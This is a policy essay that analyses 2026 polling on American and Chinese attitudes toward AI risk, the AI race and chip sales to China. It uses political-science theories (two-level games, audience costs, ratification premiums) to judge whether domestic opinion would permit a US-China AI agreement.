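*Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026), an analysis of the Chicago Council's annual survey, found that 51% of Americans in July 2026 called AI a critical threat to their country's vital interests over the next ten years. The share who said AI's benefits were not worth its social and political risks rose from 27% in 2025 to 39%. Only 21% said the benefits were worth the risks, and 40% said they did not know enough to judge.

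In the same survey, 52% said there was too little regulation of technologies like AI, and 15% said too much. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation (60% to 45%). Among Republicans, 54% of those outside the MAGA movement wanted more, compared with 40% of those in it.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, beginning during Xi's visit to Washington. When asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast".

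Many Americans also worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned about this and 35% somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), released two weeks earlier, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

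The size of these majorities depends partly on whether the pollster lets people say they don't know. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 13 points more than in the Chicago Council's survey. But 16% of the Council's respondents said they did not know enough to answer, while 1% of Annenberg's were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 63% in the Council's survey and 66% in Annenberg's wanted more regulation.

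On the speed of AI, however, a "not sure" option seems to have made no difference to the share who were worried. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey that offered this option, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In September, 64% said "too quickly". People without a firm view may choose "about right" when a poll has no "not sure" option, though the time between the surveys makes this uncertain.

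Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The wording changed only the size of the gap, so the general finding that Americans are worried about AI is about as well established as polling can make it.

It is less clear what they are worried about. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Concern about a hostile government's use of AI would fall under the first answer. The Chicago Council's "critical threat" question also doesn't specify whether the threat comes from the technology, the companies or China, so the 51% may include both people who want an AI agreement and people who want an arms race.

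Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want to restrict its military use either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who considered AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. One possible reason is that people who consider a technology dangerous do not want an enemy to be the only one who has it.

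### Whether Americans want to stay ahead

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half consider it very important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. The share answering "extremely or very important" was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it rose from 26% among people aged 18–29 to 56% among those aged 65 and over.

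RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a spring 2025 survey in which 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. This is compatible with Pew Research Center's survey, in which 77% said that leadership was at least "somewhat important", roughly equivalent to a 6, although RAND's results make the public look much more competitive.

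A smaller share of respondents called winning the AI race important in a poll that let them reject the idea of a race. In the YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, a quarter of respondents, including 35% of Democrats, chose the answer that AI is not a "race" and that everyone benefits from technological progress. Another 32% said winning was very important and 18% said it was somewhat important, for a total of 50%, although the think tank's summary gives 54%. The sample and wording differ from Pew's, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap between 50% and Pew's 77%.

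Americans disagree about who is winning, or at least the polls do:

- Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure.
- YouGov asked about each country's AI research separately in May 2026. For both countries, 48% said it was better than average or the best in the world.
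- A 15-country poll by the research company Public First found that just over half of Americans saw the United States as the leading AI power, according to Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*.

Public First's respondents may have had no easy way to avoid choosing a country, but this would explain the difference from Pew's result only if about three-quarters of the people who told Pew "equal" or "not sure" would have picked the United States. That is possible, but a difference in samples is at least as likely an explanation. The uncertainty about which country Americans think is ahead matters because, as with military strength, people who think their own side is ahead may see equal limits as giving up a lead, while Americans who think China is ahead may see such limits as a way to hold China back.

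In the Chicago Council's July 2025 survey, 58% of respondents said keeping the American edge in "high technology" was a very important goal, but the question was not specifically about AI. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so the result does not show what they would give up for it. The AP-NORC poll does not measure such trade-offs either. About eight in ten of its respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, so at least a quarter must have said both.

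### Selling chips to China

Americans are more united on denying China advanced AI chips than on winning an AI race. In the poll for American Compass, 58% wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33% would allow sales of only less advanced chips, and 9% would allow sales of the best ones. Support for a full ban was 67% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats, but only 39% among Generation Z.

The think tank campaigns for such a ban, and the wording of its question slightly favors one. Respondents first read that the United States was "far ahead of China" in advanced AI chips. They then read the argument that selling chips would make American companies leaders in the Chinese market and the rebuttal that China would never allow this, with no reply from supporters of sales. Even so, the result is broadly in line with the Chicago Council's July 2025 finding that 68% supported a ban on selling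 sensitive high-tech products to China. The Council does not campaign for such a ban.

Many Americans who oppose chip sales to China still want an economic deal with it. American Compass classified 39% of its respondents as strong China hawks because they called China a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Of these hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi for more economic cooperation, and 24% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Among all respondents, the split was 66% to 12%.

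### What happens when caution has a price

Large majorities prefer caution to speed, but the majority is smaller in some polls whose questions describe more of the downsides caution might have. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters told Fox News they preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentions China, but respondents could choose the careful approach without accepting that China would get ahead.

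*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

Americans may accept stricter regulation more readily than a slowdown. Gallup found in 2025 that only 9% wanted the government to prioritise speed over rules for safety and data security. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), from the polling company Change Research, reports that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI as a result, but it does not give exact percentages. In the company's poll a year earlier, a majority also wanted to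 keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so some voters evidently want both safety and the lead, and choose safety only when a pollster makes them choose.

The clearest sign that mentioning China changes Americans' views on AI policy comes from an undated poll, from 2024 or earlier, by the Republican-aligned America's New Majority Project. The project asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it, then asked them again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for allowing rapid development rose from 19% to 33%.

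| Poll | What respondents weighed | Caution | Speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Requiring independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules against the fastest possible development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, 2025 | Managing risks against staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limiting rapid development against allowing it | 66% | 19% |
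| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The same choice, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | 50% | 33% |
| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead to China | majority | minority |
| Goddard, 2026 | Reducing the risk to humanity against potentially falling behind | split | split |

Gallup's 80% is what remains after subtracting the 9% who chose speed and the 11% who were unsure.

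The polls in the table differ in date, sample and subject as well as wording, so comparing them cannot show how much of the variation comes from the mention of China. The poll that asked people twice removes those differences, but people who hear the same question again after a warning about China can guess what the pollster is interested in, and some will change their answer to match. In a split-sample experiment, the pollster would give the warning to a random half of respondents and ask everyone once, but none of these polls appears to have done that.

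The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways in its 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority*. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Some of that range reflects real differences between the proposals, since the 59% was for national-security testing of the most capable models. But a campaigner could still choose which of these figures to put in a headline. An earlier poll for the institute, in June 2024, found that 75% of voters in both parties preferred a careful, controlled approach over being first, TIME reported.

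### What Americans have said about agreements

America's New Majority Project also seems to be the only pollster that has asked Americans whether China would keep an AI agreement. In its poll, 74% of respondents, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development. Only 4% trusted it a great deal.

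This is the closest any public poll comes to a negotiator's problem, but it has several limits. Americans think worse of the Communist Party than of "China", so naming the party probably raised the figure. The poll predates most of the recent improvement in American views of China. It did not ask whether Americans would trust their own government to comply. The China specialists in the CSIS survey mostly doubted both governments, so the 74% may partly reflect doubt about governments in general.

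Among Generation Z respondents, 16% trusted the Communist Party a great deal to comply, four times the national share. Roser warns that polls of volunteers can be badly wrong on such questions. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its random panel the same question. If the project also used volunteers, much of the 16% could come from people who clicked through the questionnaire without reading it.

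People can distrust China and still favour limits on American AI. At first, 66% of the project's respondents favoured such limits and 74% did not trust China to comply, so at least 40% held both views. Some of them may have changed their minds after considering a Chinese lead in AI.

The best evidence on a treaty with enforcement comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards the treaty and an international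 agency to enforce it.

Each argument against the treaty convinced at least 60% of respondents, and each argument in favour convinced 74% to 81%. One argument against was that limits on the United States and its allies could give the upper hand to enemies that decide to use such weapons. At least 34% of respondents must have found that argument convincing and still favoured the treaty.

Support was almost equal among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), though overall support had fallen from 81% in March 2024. The result is a limited guide to support for an AI agreement with China. The proposal covered one kind of weapon and many countries, the sample came from opt-in panels, and respondents got a balanced briefing that voters in a real debate would not get. The proposal included the enforcement agency from the start, so the survey did not measure support for a treaty without one.

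Americans are much less willing to share AI research with China than medical research. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, 53% thought they should not and 36% were not sure. For medical research, 39% said they should. Concern about AI in particular therefore explains much of the reluctance. This reluctance could be a problem for an agreement that requires companies to exchange safety information, because opponents could call that sharing research. A channel for reporting accidents, like the one Trump and Xi have agreed to set up, would be easier to defend, since each side could report an incident without explaining how its models work.

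### What people in China say about AI

People in China seem to worry less about uncontrolled AI than about the United States. In its 2025 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University asked how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Challenge | Average | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition between China and the United States | 3.60 | 58% |
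| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 43% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 41% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 29% |

The published percentages add up to about 102.6%, so the last column scales them to 100%. Competition with the United States ranked first of the 17 challenges, and uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth. Respondents were more concerned about AI in weapons-related fields, which ranked seventh, than about uncontrolled AI. Concern about AI in nuclear applications had risen notably since 2024.

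The 29% is not directly comparable with the 51% of Americans who called AI a critical threat. The American question covered all kinds of AI, including effects on jobs and politics, while the Chinese question described a future system out of control. The Chinese survey is also more than a year old, and AI has advanced a long way since then. Its sample, like the institute's 2024 sample, probably included too many graduates. Other international polls have usually found people in China more optimistic about AI than Americans, but most rely on online samples that lean towards urban, educated people.

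Chinese respondents probably censor themselves less when asked about AI than when asked about Xi or the United States. The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of growth and also says it must stay under human control, so both enthusiasm and concern are safe answers.

Chinese respondents saw some room to work with the United States on subjects related to AI. When CISS asked how much room there was for cooperation in various fields, trade scored highest, averaging 3.31 out of 5, followed by people-to-people exchanges, international security and technological innovation. Climate change and public health scored lower, and regional conflicts lowest. An AI agreement would combine security and technology, which both ranked in the middle. Joint research seems popular in principle, since international scientific cooperation was among the options respondents chose most often when asked how China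 should open up further.

Far more Chinese respondents rated a "technological blockade" a high threat than said the same of uncontrolled AI, and American chip controls are the obvious example. Combining safety cooperation with continued chip controls suits American opinion well, but people in China might see it as an agreement on the lesser danger that leaves the greater one in place. No one has asked them about such a bargain, however, and only about 8% considered technological competition the most important factor in relations with the United States, compared with 52% for economic and trade interests.

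The closest thing to a Chinese poll on AI cooperation is the survey of students at elite universities, most of whom thought AI would not be safe unless the two countries cooperated. It is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and the students were judging whether cooperation is necessary, not whether the United States would keep its side of a deal.

### Whether distrust makes an agreement less popular

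Distrust of China seems to make Americans less willing to slow AI development alone, but there is no good evidence that it makes them less willing to accept limits that bind both countries.

Republicans trust China less than Democrats do, but in two surveys they were about as likely to support limits, which suggests that distrust does not reduce support for limits in general. Before they had considered the threat of a Chinese lead, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats told America's New Majority Project that they wanted to limit rapid AI development. Republicans were also as likely as Democrats to support the treaty on autonomous weapons in the Maryland survey. But the first result is about domestic policy and the second is about a treaty that did not name China, so Republicans might react differently to an agreement that Xi had signed.

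It is even harder to say whether distrust increases the demand for verification. People who expect cheating could logically insist on inspections, and the enforcement agency may have kept Republicans supportive in the Maryland survey. But people who are sure that China will cheat may also expect it to deceive the inspectors, and reject an agreement with or without inspections. No poll has compared support for the same AI agreement with and without verification.

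A split-sample experiment could settle this. Researchers would describe an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems and divide respondents at random into four groups. Two groups would read that the agreement was with China, and two that it was with "other leading countries". In each pair, one group would also read that inspectors could check whether everyone was complying. Suppose the results were as follows:

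| Partner | Support without inspections | Support with inspections | Gain from inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other leading countries | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| China | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

In this invented example, naming China lowers support by 20 points without inspections but by only 5 with them. Inspections therefore add 15 points more support when China is named than when it isn't, and that difference would be the extra demand for verification that comes from having China as the partner.

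The experiment would need a large sample because the 15 points depend on four separate estimates, each with its own error. With n people in each group and support near one half, the standard error is

√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would have 250 in each group, a standard error of 6.3 points, and a margin of error of plus or minus 12.4 points. That would be barely enough to detect the effect in the example. With 4,000 people, the margin of error would be plus or minus 6.2 points.

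Researchers could run the same experiment in China, with the United States as the partner, if officials approved the questionnaire. In both countries, they could also ask whether people would accept foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. An agreement with inspections would probably require both sides to accept them, and people who want to inspect a rival's data centres may be much less willing to let the rival inspect theirs.

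## How opinion limits American leaders

Public opinion limits an American president mainly through Congress, and its effect depends on the legal form of the agreement. Trump met Xi three times in 2026 although most MAGA Republicans wanted to limit China's power, and there is no sign that voters punished him for it. But none of the understandings the two leaders have announced requires the United States to give up any of its lead in AI.

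### From a poll number to a decision

Voters can restrain a president directly only if enough of them have an opinion about a policy, care about it when they vote, notice what the president did and blame the president for it. Each condition excludes some voters. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. A majority supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing, so at most 17% had heard a lot.

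Suppose an AI agreement got the same attention, and that 40% of Americans opposed it, the same share who wanted to limit China's power in July 2026. If opponents followed the news as closely as everyone else, the share who both opposed the agreement and had heard a lot about it would be

0.40 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. Few of those would vote on it. In the Chicago Council's July survey, only 2% of Americans named the war with Iran as the most important issue for their vote, according to Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026), in *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*. If 2% of the attentive opponents felt that way about an AI agreement, it would decide the votes of between one and two people in a thousand. The real number could be several times higher, because opponents usually pay more attention than other people and a hostile campaign could make more voters notice.

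Politicians may respond to a poll because they expect voters to punish them if they don't. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a military crisis and gave them randomly varied information about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they believed that defying the public would be very damaging politically. In a second experiment, Israeli and American citizens evaluated parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

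The second experiment gives an upper limit on how much security policy matters in an election, because it showed respondents each candidate's position, which most real voters don't see. The first experiment is better evidence for this question, but it was about war, and Israeli politicians may expect voters to care more about security than American politicians do.

### Putnam's two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, interest groups and voters at home who have to accept the result. A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that would win approval at home. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

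Suppose that possible AI agreements lie on a scale from 0 (no limits on American AI development) to 100 (a complete halt), and that China would reject anything below 30. If the president alone decides and would accept anything up to 60, any agreement between 30 and 60 is possible. If Congress has to approve it by majority vote, and the member casting the deciding vote accepts nothing above 40, the range narrows to between 30 and 40. If the agreement is a treaty and the 67th most willing senator accepts nothing above 20, no deal is possible, even though the president and a majority of Congress want one.

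A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could win approval at home, helps a negotiator, who can tell the other side that the Senate will accept nothing more. It also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a leader signs an agreement in good faith and then fails to get it approved. Chinese negotiators therefore have to judge the Senate as well as the president.

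Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but were too weak to get it adopted until foreign governments also asked for it. An AI agreement could work similarly. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and a Chinese promise to limit AI would weaken the argument that American limits would only let China get ahead.

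### Treaty, executive agreement or joint statement

The president's choice of legal form determines whose approval an agreement needs.

| Form | Approval it needs | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | By withdrawing, usually after a notice period |
| Agreement that Congress approves | A majority in each house, and often 60 senators to end debate | By withdrawing, though Congress may object |
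| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing law | By withdrawing |
| Joint statement | The president alone | By ignoring it |

Because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, very few possible agreements can be ratified when the parties disagree. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 because Democrats had a large majority. Kreps and colleagues report that 90% of the Democrats and 32% of the Republicans who voted supported it. In a Senate with 50 members from each party, the same percentages would give 61 votes (45 + 16), six short of the 67 needed if everyone voted.

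A president can avoid that vote but may still need the approval of Congress as a whole. A 1961 law bars the government from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. It is unclear whether the law would cover a limit on training AI models, since a model can have both military and civilian uses. Even an agreement that needs no formal approval may depend on Congress for money or changes in the law.

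The 2026 understandings belong in or near the last row of the table. Besides the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, the governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not need a Senate vote for any of this, so the American win-set was close to whatever Trump would accept. But such commitments are easy to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that the Senate never approved as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018.

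### Audience costs

Voters may also punish a leader for breaking a public commitment, whatever they think of the policy. An audience cost is the domestic support a leader loses by backing down. James Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments in a crisis escalate in public, and each step increases the support their leaders would lose at home by backing down. This makes their threats more believable, because a leader who would lose a lot of support by backing down is less likely to do it.

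Audience costs could make an AI agreement more credible, because Beijing has more reason to trust a president's signature if Americans would punish the president for breaking the agreement. But they could also prevent an agreement, because Americans would punish a president who accepted limits on AI after publicly ruling them out.

Michael Tomz tested the theory in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). A national sample of Americans read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In the first version 33% disapproved of the president, compared with 49% in the second, so breaking the commitment raised disapproval by 16 points.

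All of Tomz's respondents knew about the broken threat because they had just read about it. If only 17% of real voters had heard a lot about it, as with New START, and the others did not react, the 16-point loss would shrink to about 2.7 points (16 × 0.17). In experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, a president also lost less support when he justified backing down by citing new information.

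In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found little sign of audience costs in real crises. Leaders usually avoided making threats too clear to back away from. Voters cared more about whether they liked the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent.

*Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, separates two reasons voters might disapprove of a president who makes an empty threat. They might object to the threat of force itself or to the failure to follow through. Experiments like Tomz's attribute both objections to inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger found that such experiments may therefore overstate how much people care about consistency, and that the balance between the two objections depends on which voters a leader relies on.

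Nearly all the evidence for audience costs comes from experiments, which researchers now run in large numbers. *Bringing the Public Back In* counts 27 articles with a survey experiment on the American public in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* alone between 2020 and 2024. Showing that a real president lost votes to audience costs is much harder, since many things affect an election at once.

Trump's statements on AI suggest that the political damage from inconsistency can be small. In September the White House announced the dialogue with China a day after he posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was. No poll appears to have measured whether this lost him any support, but he has since gone further, with the understanding on military AI in November. However, the dialogue departed only slightly from his post, and a binding limit on American companies would depart from it much more.

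### Hawks, doves and peace offers

Americans have long said that "only Nixon could go to China", meaning that President Richard Nixon's record as an anti-communist protected him from criticism when he visited Beijing in 1972. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea in survey experiments. They found that hawks, leaders with a record of toughness towards an adversary, are in a better position at home than doves to start a reconciliation. Respondents had more confidence in a peace offer when it came from a hawk, and saw the hawk who made it as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the offer succeeded or failed.

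Researchers measure this advantage by comparing how approval changes when a hawk and a dove each make a peace offer. In an invented example, a hawk's approval rises from 50% to 55% after an offer, while a dove's falls from 50% to 42%. The hawk's advantage is 5 − (−8) = 13 percentage points. Comparing changes removes the effect of any general liking for hawks or for peace offers. In a real case, the size of the advantage would depend on how well people knew the leader and how much the offer gave away.

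Trump's record on trade is hawkish, so on this theory he should lose less support by dealing with Xi than a Democrat would. The split among Republicans partly supports this, since Trump kept the confidence of most of them on China even though many did not support the policy of cooperation. But their confidence was measured in March 2026, before the year's first summit.

### What it costs to win over the Senate

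Kreps and colleagues studied the same question among senators, with a mathematical model and case studies rather than an experiment. In the model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether a rival will keep an arms control treaty, but most senators do not. They have to infer it from who supports the treaty. Each politician judges a level of military spending by the formula

satisfaction = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

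where m is the share of resources that the politician's own country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international influence compared with spending at home. Hawks have a high g. The first part of the formula falls as military spending rises, and the second part rises because the country gains influence. A little calculus gives the spending level each politician likes best:

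m = √(g × r) − r

Suppose both countries spend a quarter of their resources (0.25). A senator with g = 1 prefers to spend √0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, the current level. A hawk with g = 1.44 prefers 0.35, and a dove with g = 0.64 prefers 0.15.

The dove wants to cut spending to 0.15 even if the rival cuts nothing, so when a dovish president signs a treaty, the senator cannot tell whether the president trusts the rival or wanted the cuts anyway. A hawkish president's signature is evidence that the treaty is safe, because the hawk would like to spend more and would sign only if the rival seemed likely to comply.

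A dovish president can solve the problem by persuading a hawkish specialist in the Senate to endorse the treaty, usually in exchange for more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can trust the endorsement even when they know what the president conceded, because the specialist would have demanded more if the rival were likely to cheat.

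Their case studies compare two pairs of arms control agreements with Moscow. The Republican presidents, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, won approval easily. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain, in which he would raise defence spending in exchange for approval of the SALT II treaty, but a series of crises then worsened American views of the Soviet Union and he withdrew the treaty from consideration.

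The table gives some of the votes that Kreps and colleagues list.

| Agreement | Party of the president who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Democratic | No vote | – | – |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
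| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Democratic | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START | Democratic | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

The full list has 15 agreements. All nine that Republican presidents signed eventually won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed. This difference could easily be chance. If two of the 15 had failed at random, the probability that Democrats had signed both would be (6 × 5) / (15 × 14), or one in seven. The case studies are better evidence because they show what presidents offered in exchange for votes, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences in the treaties themselves.

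The model suggests that Trump could get an AI agreement through the Senate with fewer concessions to senators than a Democrat would need. A president known to favour slower AI development would be in the dove's position, since senators would suspect that the president wanted the limits whether or not China complied. According to Kreps and colleagues, growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats increases the concessions a dove must make and gives Democratic presidents a reason to avoid a Senate vote altogether.

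To win Senate support for an AI agreement, a president would most obviously offer more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama offered to raise defence spending. Beijing may object more to chip controls, because they directly target Chinese companies. The concession needed to win over the Senate could then make China unwilling to sign.

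### Trump's summits and Republican voters

Trump's China policy in 2026 is a useful test of these theories because it went against the wishes of the president's most loyal supporters. In the July survey that Kafura reports, 63% of MAGA Republicans wanted to limit China's power, as did at most 43% of other Republicans. Since MAGA supporters made up 61% of the party, the share of all Republicans who wanted to do so was

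0.61 × 0.63 + 0.39 × 0.43 ≈ 0.38 + 0.17 = 0.55

or 55% at most. Trump was therefore out of step with a clear majority of MAGA supporters but only a narrow majority of the party.

Trump met Xi twice more after that survey. Strong opposition among a president's core supporters evidently does not prevent summits, at least when the president is not facing re-election. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so MAGA voters could show their disapproval at the polls only by voting against other Republicans or not voting.

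### China in the midterm elections

Republicans lost the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but there is little reason to blame the summits. No exit poll appears to have asked voters about the summits. In the July survey, Smeltz and colleagues found that 37% of Americans named inflation and the cost of living as the most important issue for their vote, 19% named government corruption, 19% control of Congress and 2% the Iran war. At most 23% could therefore have named China or any other subject.

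Foreign policy can also affect votes through prices. Few people named the Iran war as their main issue, but 86% said it was bad for the cost of living, and 76% said the same of tariffs on Chinese goods. If Trump's China policy lost Republicans votes, the tariffs are a more likely cause than the meetings with Xi. Voters who dislike high prices have a reason to welcome a trade truce, but not necessarily limits on AI.

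A May 2026 poll for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, also found that voters judged relations with China mainly by their economic effects. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that the 1,000 registered voters surveyed considered the most important issues in the relationship to be protecting jobs and supply chains, and stopping unfair trade and intellectual property theft. They worried most about cyberattacks and economic dependence, and ranked a possible invasion of Taiwan low.

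Voters in that poll trusted Republicans over Democrats to manage relations with China by 4 points, which is within the margin of error of nearly 6 points for a gap between two answers. Democrats led by 9 points on diplomacy in general. Third Way advises Democratic candidates to close the gap on China by being consistently tough on the country, so the party may campaign against a deal that looks soft even though most of its voters favour cooperation.

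After the elections, *Affordability vs. Accountability* (Smeltz and Dong, 2026) found that Americans had measured expectations of what the new Congress could achieve. China may matter more in 2028. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings report on the autumn survey presents its findings as a guide for the new Congress and presidential candidates to the compromises with China that Americans might accept.

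### How Congress reacted

Congress was much less friendly to the summits than the polls might suggest. ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026) reports that Congress received Xi far more coldly than the White House did during his September visit. Senators clashed over trade, AI, religious freedom and Beijing's alleged repression of its critics abroad, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

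Democrats pressed Trump both to make a deal with China on AI and to be tougher on technology. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues urged him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how the most advanced AI models are developed, tested and used, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Even if all 17 were senators, they would provide only a quarter of the 67 votes that a treaty might need. As the summit began, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim as part of the Democrats' pressure on Trump over export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The two demands are compatible, and together they resemble the mix of cooperation and limits that most Americans chose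 in 2025.

Republicans have also moved towards tighter chip controls, even though Trump was courting Xi. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year and presidents seldom veto it, so adding a measure to it is a good way to get the measure past a reluctant White House.

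The pressure grew in November after a security scandal at the American chipmaker Nvidia. Senior lawmakers of both parties called for tighter controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Many Republicans signalled support for a bill, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Within days, the Commerce Department tightened the rules itself, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The timing suggests the administration was responding to Congress, but it may also have had its own reasons.

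The scandal, lawmakers' own views of national security and the chance to attack Nvidia or the president seem to explain the sudden pressure from Congress better than public opinion does. Americans were becoming friendlier to China at the time, and Democratic support for technology restrictions was lower than under Biden. Still, most Americans support banning sales of sensitive technology to China, so members of Congress ran little risk with voters by demanding tighter controls.

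### Whether opinion would accept limits on AI

Public opinion may now permit an AI agreement with China. A majority of Americans favour cooperation, few base their vote on China policy, and Trump's supporters did not stop the summits. In the Third Way poll, 69% of voters wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. A president could also make an executive agreement or issue a joint statement without congressional approval.

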